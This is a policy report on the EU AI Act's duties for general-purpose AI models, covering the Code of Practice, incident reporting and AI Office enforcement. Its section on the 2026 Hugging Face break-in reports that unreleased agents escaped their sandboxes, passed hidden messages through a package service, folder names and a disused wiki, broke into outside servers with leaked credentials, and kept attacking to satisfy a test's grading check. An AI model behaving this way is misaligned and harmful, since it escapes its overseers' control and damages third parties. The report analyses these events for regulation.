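Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", and the guidelines do not count the compute that trained the teacher. Suppose Northmere trains a student with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP. A teacher with a trillion parameters generated one trillion of those tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the text is not public. The total is then about a quarter of the systemic-risk threshold, even if the student has learned much of the teacher's skill at hacking. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before later amendments, covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million.

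A model can also do more after training if it uses more compute on each task, for instance by reasoning for longer or running as many copies at once. Two customers can therefore get very different results from the same weights. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) found that agents using extremely large amounts of reasoning were the main drivers of the break-in that July. The EU total includes the compute used to train a model to reason, but not the compute used to run it later.

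The AI Act relaxes some duties for providers of open-weight models. They do not have to keep technical documentation for regulators, supply documentation to companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative if they are based elsewhere. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because publishing weights reveals little about either.

To qualify for the exemption, a model's licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. A licence that bans commercial use or requires large companies to negotiate separately does not qualify. The provider must also publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, and cannot charge for access. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the exemption ends altogether if the model poses systemic risk.

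The exemption is based on the idea that open models aid research and are already transparent. It makes sense to deny it to systemic-risk models, because transparency does not stop an attacker from removing a model's safeguards. The weakness of this limit is that it depends on a compute threshold. A distilled open model can stay below 10²⁵ FLOP and keep the exemption unless the Commission designates it as a systemic-risk model.

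### The break-in at Hugging Face

The hardest case is a model that only its developer uses. In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release, the most important of which it calls Internal Model 1, or IM1. The models worked as agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), and many training tasks did not allow internet access or contact between agents. But the sandboxes could reach Artifactory, a service that supplies software packages, and the agents discovered they could leave files there for one another. On 26 May, one agent got onto the internet by making Artifactory send requests on its behalf.

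Engineers had noticed the traffic in May, but the leaders who handled an Artifactory outage in early July did not realise that agents were using the service as a message board. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and resumed its tests.

The test that led to the break-in was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to see what the models could do. There were 198 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

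By 8 July, IM1 agents had rebuilt the board by hiding messages in folder names, and they soon looked for answers outside OpenAI. On 10 July, one found login credentials for Hugging Face that users had accidentally made public. The agents used these and previously unknown flaws to run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and take a limited amount of private data. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model, played a smaller part, repeating one of the attacks and copying some private test data into a public dataset.

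*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) cites an independent investigation by the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research. It found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, most agents already had the correct answer. They had read online that the test also checked how a model found the answer, so they kept attacking to satisfy this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

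Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and went to the police before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, the day the agents gained control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI linked the alarm to the attack the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July. It then locked away IM1's weights and delayed training runs. The immediate damage was limited, but Booth notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

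Other companies' tests also reached real systems. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins between 30 July and 9 September. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) says that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, so they did not have to escape. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. OpenAI's agents also spent two months passing messages on a disused German wiki, making roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

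### Did the AI Act cover an unreleased model?

Three provisions of the AI Act exempt work before release:

- **Article 2(8)** excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but this exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions.
- **Article 2(6)** excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development.
- **Article 3(63)** leaves models used for research, development or prototyping before market placement out of the definition of a general-purpose model.

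The drafters wrote the testing exemption with tests that stay inside the laboratory in mind. MLex (2026) reported in September that it was unclear how the exemption applied once a model had escaped and attacked a real company. One can reasonably argue that the attack was no longer a test, or that it had become a test in real-world conditions, and either reading would remove the exemption. Even then, the duties for systemic-risk models apply only to a provider that has placed a model on the EU market, and OpenAI never released IM1.

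"Placing on the market" can include internal use as well as public release. The European Commission counts internal use if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, finds another basis for covering internal use in the Act's recitals, which explain its articles. If a company builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Frontier developers usually do this when they give a model tools and permissions for internal work. However, the Act ties "putting into service" to use in the EU, so a system that ran only in the United States might not qualify. Pistillo calls the coverage of internal deployment an open question.

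The main argument against a broad exemption is that duties for systemic-risk models apply throughout a model's life, which the European Commission dates from the start of the main training run. The Commission expects providers to assess risks continuously, and the Act's recitals call for adequate cybersecurity throughout. A provider may also have to notify the Commission before training ends, which would make little sense if the law did not apply to a model until its release.

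This argument is persuasive for a model that eventually goes on sale and for new tests of one already on sale. It is weaker for IM1, because a company normally becomes a model's provider by placing it on the market. But the duties for a model on the EU market would extend to IM1 if the two shared a main training run, because the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one such run as the same model.

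The Commission told MLex that using models internally in the way OpenAI and Anthropic had "might" count as placing them on the market, and that it would assess each incident individually. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty and that the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be that broad. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, said the Act could not be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment.

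OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Stan (2026) notes in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI disclosed its role.

California's law covers a developer from the time it starts training a model above the threshold, whether or not the model reaches the market. It also requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use. Even so, the regulator may not learn what an unreleased model did. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that OpenAI may not have had to report the break-in under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. Three of the four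 kinds of reportable incident in those laws require actual harm, such as injury. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Some of these difficulties disappear if the law regulates the developer as a whole. The failures at OpenAI included a shared software service that the agents could exploit, a test with reduced safeguards, and a warning whose significance did not reach the people who needed to know. A rule could require any company that spends, say, $1 billion a year on AI research to secure its test environments and investigate such warnings, whichever model is running, so nobody would have to decide whether IM1 was on the market. Brundage and colleagues make a similar case for audits, arguing that examining a model in isolation can lead to the wrong conclusion because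 risk comes from the interaction of a company's software, hardware and governance.

Under a company threshold, developers would also find it harder to avoid the rules by stopping a training run just below a compute limit. They could instead label AI research as something else or spread their spending across subsidiaries, which is why California counts affiliates' revenue. These are familiar problems in tax and competition law, and regulators have tools for them.

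The objection about small developers is more serious. Distillation and open weights may let a firm with modest revenue produce a model that is dangerous in one field, and a rule based on spending would not cover it. Such a rule could also cover a bank that spends heavily on AI without building anything near the frontier. Regulators who supervise whole companies can also end up reviewing procedures without examining what a particular model can do. Northmere might have excellent procedures and still be about to sell a tool that helps attackers more than defenders.

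Company size and capability tests work better together. Company size can determine which developers a regulator supervises continuously, including their internal use of models, while capability tests determine which safeguards a particular model needs. Regulators would still need the power to designate individual models from small firms. California already combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold, but it does not measure capability. The EU has a capability-based definition and the power to designate models, but its duties still depend on whether a model has reached the market.

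## The duties the EU AI Act places on general-purpose models

The AI Act regulates certain uses of AI and, separately, the general-purpose models that many AI products run on. It bans nine practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work. It sets requirements for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Its transparency rules require chatbot companies to tell people they are talking to an AI, and deepfakes to be labelled. In July 2026, an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The Omnibus also added the ninth ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people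 without their consent.

The duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates. They have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### What the Act requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out:

- **Technical documentation.** The provider records how it trained and tested the model, including the data, computing resources and energy it used, and gives this to the AI Office on request.
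- **Information for other companies.** Businesses that build on the model must receive enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. The provider has to offer this without waiting for them to ask.
- **Copyright policy.** The provider needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to recognise works whose owners have reserved their rights.
- **Training-data summary.** The provider publishes a summary of the content it used for training, following a template from the AI Office.

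Only the last of these duties produces something the public can read. A hospital that buys software built on Northmere's model has no right under Article 53 to see Northmere's test results.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, which has to publish a list of such models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the text of four further duties:

- **Evaluation.** The provider tests the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to defeat its safeguards or provoke harmful behaviour.
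- **Risk reduction.** It assesses and reduces systemic risks that could come from developing, selling or using the model.
- **Incident reporting.** It tracks serious incidents and reports them to the AI Office "without undue delay".
- **Cybersecurity.** It adequately protects the model and the physical infrastructure that the model runs on.

Article 55 doesn't specify how much risk is too much, who should run the tests or how many days count as undue delay. European standards bodies would normally fill such gaps, but as the think tank interface points out, they can take years. The Act therefore lets providers rely on a code of practice until a standard is ready.

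### The Code of Practice

Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting of the Code. The process began in July 2024 and involved more than 1,400 participants from companies, universities, civil society, rightsholders and governments. According to the European Commission, they sent over 1,600 written submissions across three rounds of consultation. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 and on 1 August confirmed it as an official way to show compliance.

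The Code has three chapters. The first, on transparency, gives providers a standard form for their documentation and commits them to keep it accurate, secure and up to date. The second, on copyright, commits them to adopt and maintain a copyright policy, prohibit infringing uses in their terms and name a contact for complaints. These two chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models.

The safety and security chapter, by far the most demanding, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments that turn Article 55's broad wording into procedures. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

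### From notification to release

Northmere crossed the systemic-risk threshold when it gave its model extra training on programming. Suppose it has signed the Code and wants to sell access in the EU. Its first step is to notify the Commission within two weeks.

Northmere must then finalise a safety framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it. In the framework, the company must explain when it will run quick tests during development, which levels of capability require which safeguards, and who is responsible for managing the risks. It must also forecast when it will build a model that exceeds the highest capability level its models have reached so far.

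Each time Northmere updates the framework, it must include a changelog explaining what changed and why. Zhu found that companies with voluntary frameworks often weakened their commitments without making that clear, and the changelog requirement responds to this problem. But the AI Office may be the only outsider that sees the full log, because the Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

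Next, Northmere identifies the risks. The Code lists four that every signatory must examine:

- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

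Northmere must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk it finds, it writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. A scenario might be a criminal gang using the model to break into a hospital's computers. The estimate can be a numerical probability or a word such as "moderate". Northmere's testers must draw out at least as much of the model's capability as a realistic attacker could, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The Code suggests that testers should usually have at least 20 business days.

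The Code calls for tests by qualified outside evaluators as well as Northmere's own tests. These evaluators must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. Where appropriate, they should be able to test the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

Under one of two exceptions, a company can skip outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. This broadly means that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and that the company knows of nothing else that would materially increase the risk. The reference can be a model that has been through the Code's full process or one that was on the market before July 2025, provided the company has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Northmere cannot use this exception for cyberattacks, because its model finds flaws that earlier ones missed.

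The other exception applies if the company looks for outside evaluators early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and cannot appoint anyone qualified. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk, and explain to the AI Office why it had no outside evaluator. This could become a significant loophole in fields with few qualified evaluators, because the company itself judges whether candidates are qualified.

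Once it has the results, Northmere decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four listed risks, it must have defined measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the level the model has reached. Northmere must also leave a safety margin in case its tests are weak or its safeguards fail.

Suppose the model produces working attacks on 28 of the 100 flawed programs in Northmere's test. Northmere adds a safety margin of 10, because a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model, for an adjusted score of 38. If the company has set the next tier at 40, it can release the model with its current safeguards. A rival with an identical model that had set the tier at 30 would have to add safeguards, such as limiting access to vetted users, and assess the risk again before release. Both companies could be following the Code, as long as each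 can justify where it set the tier.

Northmere must also protect the model's weights from outside attackers, whom the Code describes as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Companies must also defend against insiders, which under the Code can include AI models. One listed measure is running models in sandboxes, the kind of isolation that OpenAI's agents got around in 2026. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

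By the day of release, Northmere must give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. The report includes all the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. If the AI Office considers Northmere to be acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report by release and the full report up to 15 business days later. Northmere must usually update the report every six months while the model is among the company's most capable.

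Under the Code, Northmere does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report before releasing the model. In the terms of the first section, the Code combines a binding standard with confidential disclosure and leaves the release decision to the company.

The steps before release still take time. If Northmere spends 20 business days looking for outside evaluators and gives them another 20 to test the model, eight weeks will pass before it can finish its assessment. It can sell access next month as planned only if it started this work during training.

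### Reporting incidents

The Code replaces the Act's "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines for a first report. These run from when the provider learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved.

| Result of the model's involvement, direct or indirect | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
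| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The provider then sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Samwald and colleagues state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives companies less reason to withhold information.

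OpenAI linked the Hugging Face break-in to its agents on 20 July 2026. If the Code covered the unreleased model behind most of the attack, OpenAI had until 25 July to send a first report. The deadlines therefore depend heavily on a company's own monitoring. Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins only when it searched old test transcripts, so a five-day limit would have started long after the events. To prevent such delays, the Code requires signatories to look for incidents, for instance in police reports, news coverage and user complaints. A signatory that hardly looks is already breaking the Code, but the AI Office may have trouble finding this out.

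Near misses have no separate reporting deadline. A signatory must consider them when it reviews its framework, but the AI Office may not learn of an attack that the signatory's engineers stopped just in time until it appears in a revised Model Report or as background to a more serious incident.

### What signing changes, and who has signed

A provider that signs the Code gets a clearer way to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code and expects to need less information from them. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines. But the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Only a formal European standard, once there is one, will give providers a legal presumption that they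 meet the duties it covers.

A provider that doesn't sign the Code of Practice has the same duties under the Act and must show "alternative adequate means" of meeting them. It has to tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and explain why they are sufficient, for instance with a gap analysis against the Code. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. Signatories may opt out of a chapter, but they then have to prove compliance with the duties it covers in another way. They can also withdraw from the Code at any time.

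Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright separately. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were not on the list.

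Meta has signed a different EU code, on marking AI-generated content, according to the European Commission. Meta therefore objects to the contents of the general-purpose Code, not to all voluntary codes.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risk but sets no limit on how much may remain, and the Code doesn't set one either. The provider defines the risk tiers, measures its model against them and decides whether to proceed. Critics can fairly describe this as a form of self-regulation, since a company that wants to release a model has an interest in setting its tiers high.

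In November 2026, the policy groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote an open letter urging EU leaders to enforce the rules for frontier AI in full. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the signatories object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results itself. They support the Code, so their complaint is mainly that nobody verifies enough of what companies report.

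The Code also relies on industry to define good practice, since its glossary describes "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) warns that emerging practices in AI safety often leave out fundamental rights or treat them as a purely technical matter. Fundamental rights are not among the four risks that every signatory must examine, so a company must decide for itself whether its model poses a systemic risk to them. The Code partly compensates for its reliance on industry by often requiring the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice.

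Defenders of the design argue that fixed limits would soon be out of date. For example, a ban on releasing any model that could attack 40 of Northmere's hundred programs might, within a year, block models that were no longer especially dangerous, because most new models would reach that score and software makers would have repaired the flaws. A developer could also train its model to do badly on that one test. Even without fixed scores, the European Commission expects the Code to need periodic updates and plans to review it at least every two years.

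Providers also have less freedom than under purely voluntary frameworks. They must justify their tiers in writing, follow them and show the AI Office the evidence. If the Office finds a provider's measures inadequate, it can demand changes under powers covered in the next section.

The defence is convincing for test scores, but it doesn't explain why companies should choose the level of risk. A regulator could set a maximum yearly probability of a given harm and let each company choose tests to show it stays below that limit. This limit would not become outdated whenever models improved. But nobody can yet estimate such probabilities for frontier models with much confidence, so a company could choose the assumptions that gave it a passing result.

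A more practical option in the meantime is for the AI Office to compare the tiers in the frameworks it receives from all the signatories to the safety chapter. If Northmere had set a tier at 40 and its rival had set the equivalent one at 30, the Office could ask Northmere to justify the difference. This would put pressure on the most lenient companies without fixing a score in law, but the Office would need staff who understood the tests well enough to tell whether the two tiers were equivalent.

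It is harder to establish how much the Code adds to what companies were already doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compares the safety measures in the Code's third draft with the commitments and practices that leading companies had adopted voluntarily. The comparison cannot establish whether a company's framework meets the final Code, because it used a draft and companies have since revised their frameworks.

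### Objections about legal uncertainty and cost

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company would not sign the EU's AI code of practice because it created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act (post quoted in *Tech companies decide whether to sign EU's AI code of practice*). The European Commission replies that the Code creates no new obligations, because providers can comply with the Act in other ways.

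The Commission is right about the law, but in practice the Code also affects companies that haven't signed it. The gap analysis the Commission suggests would measure them against the Code. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes that when the AI Office approached them in August 2026, it expected them to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters another way. A company that believes its own tests are enough, for example, will probably have to defend that view, even though Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that lawyers at William Fry raised a similar concern soon after the Code was published.

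Signatories face uncertainty too, because words such as "appropriate" and "state of the art" leave room for disagreement. One response is a forum called the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which aims to make sure that companies apply the Code consistently. Another is more detailed guidance. In October 2026, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examined the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It explains the four roles that the Code requires:

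- overseeing how the company manages risk;
- managing the risks directly;
- supporting and monitoring the people who manage them;
- giving the board assurance that the whole arrangement works.

The report draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a checklist. The Code already gives companies one fairly clear test in this area, which is that a large company should not let the executive who monitors risk also run research or product development. The report's guidance is specific enough to answer the complaint about vagueness, but it came almost three months after enforcement began and covers only one of the safety chapter's ten commitments.

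Meta also said that the Code would restrict innovation. Providers do have to run evaluations, prepare reports and keep some documents for at least ten years. For a large developer, the delay to a release probably matters more than the wages of the people who do this work. The Code limits such delays by letting providers reuse earlier assessments that still apply, skip outside evaluation for models that add no risk, and in some cases deliver the full report after release. Refusing to sign may not save money, because ALLAI expects non-signatories to face more paperwork and closer scrutiny.

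The cost objection is more persuasive for small developers. The Code lets small and medium-sized companies submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. It gives the same relief to "small mid-caps", a category that the AI Omnibus has since written into the Act for companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. But a small company whose model has a new and dangerous ability still has to test it thoroughly, and those tests may cost the company as much as they would cost Google.

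## How the EU AI Office supervises and enforces

Supervision means checking whether a particular company is meeting its legal duties, and enforcement means making it comply or penalising it if it doesn't. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could supervise providers only informally until 2 August 2026. During that year, the AI Office had to rely on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss a provider's safety work and push for improvements.

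The AI Office is part of the Commission and has no separate legal identity. As Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, the Act treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. The Commission, which can fine American developers, also negotiates trade with the American government, and this gives it reasons unrelated to safety to act or hold back.

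After a model is released, the AI Office's main powers let it request information about the model, test it and restrict it. The Act does not require anyone to approve a model before release.

### Requesting information

A formal case normally begins with a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can ask for the documents the Act requires and anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the request is sent. Lawyers can reply for the provider, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

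Suppose the AI Office asks Northmere, the hypothetical developer with the hacking model, why its risk tier is higher than its rival's. The Office can demand the complete test records as well as an explanation. The European Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let Northmere request more time if it gives good reasons before the deadline.

### Evaluating the model

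If Northmere's answers do not settle whether it complies, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. The Office must first consult the European AI Board, which represents national governments. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the article allows access to source code and to the model through an API, the interface other software uses to send the model requests.

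Under the procedural regulation, the Commission can demand the model's weights, access to the computers that run it, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the testers did. Without that power, the provider could learn the test questions and train its next model to pass them.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with a provider during at least the previous 12 months. This rule is sensible, but it may exclude some of the best candidates, because developers hire many of the people with experience testing frontier models. Northmere can object if it thinks an expert lacks independence or the necessary skills, and the Commission then decides whether to end the appointment.

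### Ordering changes and restricting a model

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to meet a duty it has neglected or to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, it can restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as stopping further supply, and recall as getting back or disabling systems that customers already have.

Suppose the evaluators get 55 working attacks out of Northmere's model, when the company had reported 28 and added a safety margin of 10. The Commission could require Northmere to limit access to vetted security firms. Northmere may be able to propose this itself in a structured dialogue, and the Commission can then make the commitment legally binding and close the matter. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, where companies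 often settle cases by offering commitments. A settlement can protect the public sooner than a contested order. But it can end a case without a formal finding that the company broke the law, so other developers learn less about what the law requires.

Article 94 gives providers the same procedural rights that companies have under the EU's general law on product checks. These include a chance to be heard before an order is issued, unless the matter is too urgent to wait.

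An order restricting a model covers only the EU market, so a criminal elsewhere could still use Northmere's model against a European hospital. The order would also achieve little if Northmere had already published the weights.

In an emergency, the Commission can also order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must make a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act. The measures can include keeping a model off the market. This is the closest the EU comes to controlling release, but providers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

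The emergency power may also be open to legal challenge. It appears in a procedural regulation that the Commission adopted under two provisions of the Act about arrangements for evaluations and fines. A developer whose release the Commission blocked could argue that a power to stop releases needs a clearer basis in the Act itself.

### Fines

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, answers a request with false or incomplete information, refuses access to a model or ignores an order. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives one limit for all of these. If *T* is the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, then

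maximum fine = the higher of €15 million and 0.03 × *T*.

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €10 million | €300,000 | €15 million | 150% |

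Article 101 has no lower cap for small firms, so the maximum fine is proportionally much harsher for them. They are protected by the Commission's duty to keep each fine proportionate and to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The Commission must also take account of commitments the provider has made, including under a code of practice.

For a large developer, 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue. A company that expected to gain more than that by releasing a model early might risk the fine. The possibility of losing access to the European market would probably deter it more.

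Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to send a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. An earlier draft allowed 14 days, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The provider can see the documents cited in the findings, with confidential parts removed. A few named outside lawyers and experts can normally see the full file. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

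The Commission has five years after the conduct ends to impose a fine. Each step in an investigation, such as a new request for information, restarts this period. The total cannot exceed ten years unless court proceedings extend it. This gives a small team time to build a case, but a fine could arrive long after the company has replaced the model.

### How the work is divided

The AI Office alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). National authorities enforce most of the rules for AI systems, which are the products companies build from models. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees systems that EU institutions use.

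The AI Omnibus moved some of the national authorities' work to the AI Office. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Office now has sole responsibility for an AI system if the same company or corporate group developed both it and its underlying model. The Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If Northmere sells its own chatbot, the AI Office supervises both the chatbot and the model, but a national authority supervises hospital software that another firm builds on Northmere's model.

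There are exceptions for AI in regulated products, some other high-risk systems, and systems used in law enforcement, border control, finance and the courts. For its new work, the Office gained powers to inspect premises, accept binding commitments and impose periodic penalties, which build up until a company complies.

Putting the model and the chatbot under one supervisor makes sense, because a fault in the chatbot may come from the model, and a national authority would have had to ask the AI Office to investigate the model. The change also adds many products to the workload of an office whose hardest job is supervising a few frontier developers.

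Many governments were slow to set up their side of the system. The deadline for telling the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact was 2 August 2025, but only eight of the 27 member states had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in Gao (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, lists this delay among the reasons why the burden on companies was "heavier than expected". The delay matters more for the hospital software than for frontier models, which the national authorities do not supervise. Under *Article 88*, a national authority that needs help with its own work can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model.

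The scientific panel has 60 independent experts. It can send the AI Office a qualified alert about a systemic risk, which can lead to an evaluation, and it can ask the Commission to request information from a provider. The panel cannot give orders to companies, but an alert gives a documented warning to officials who might prefer to avoid a dispute.

### Complaints and whistleblowers

The AI Office opened three reporting channels when its powers took effect, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains:

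- **Complaint Tool:** for any person or organisation that wants to report the provider of an AI system that the AI Office supervises.
- **Whistleblower Tool:** for people who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models and want to report possible violations securely.
- **Downstream channel:** for companies that build on someone else's general-purpose model and believe its provider has broken the rules.

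A member of the public can therefore complain about Northmere's chatbot but has no dedicated channel for complaints about the underlying model. A company that builds on the model has a stronger position. If its complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must let the company comment before closing them.

The Whistleblower Tool may be the most valuable for frontier models, because a developer's staff can see problems that outsiders cannot. But whistleblowers can report only problems that someone has recognised, and OpenAI's engineers had not understood the warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in.

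The Office also appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist known for work on checking and controlling AI-enabled systems. His role includes helping the Office test models.

### The first four months

On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information". MLex reported that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name the companies. One set of questions covered safety and security, and another copyright and transparency. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes such requests as a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation.

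The Office used this first round mainly to learn about companies it did not already know. The requests went mostly to firms that had no informal dialogue with the Office, according to an Agence Europe report cited in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). At that stage, the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received a request.

The Commission's language became firmer in September. On the 7th, it confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the disused wiki where its agents had exchanged messages. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report arrived. The date matters because the Act requires reports "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks before the company publicly confirmed it. On the 11th, Regnier said that developers should "get their house in order" and that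 the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. By then, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

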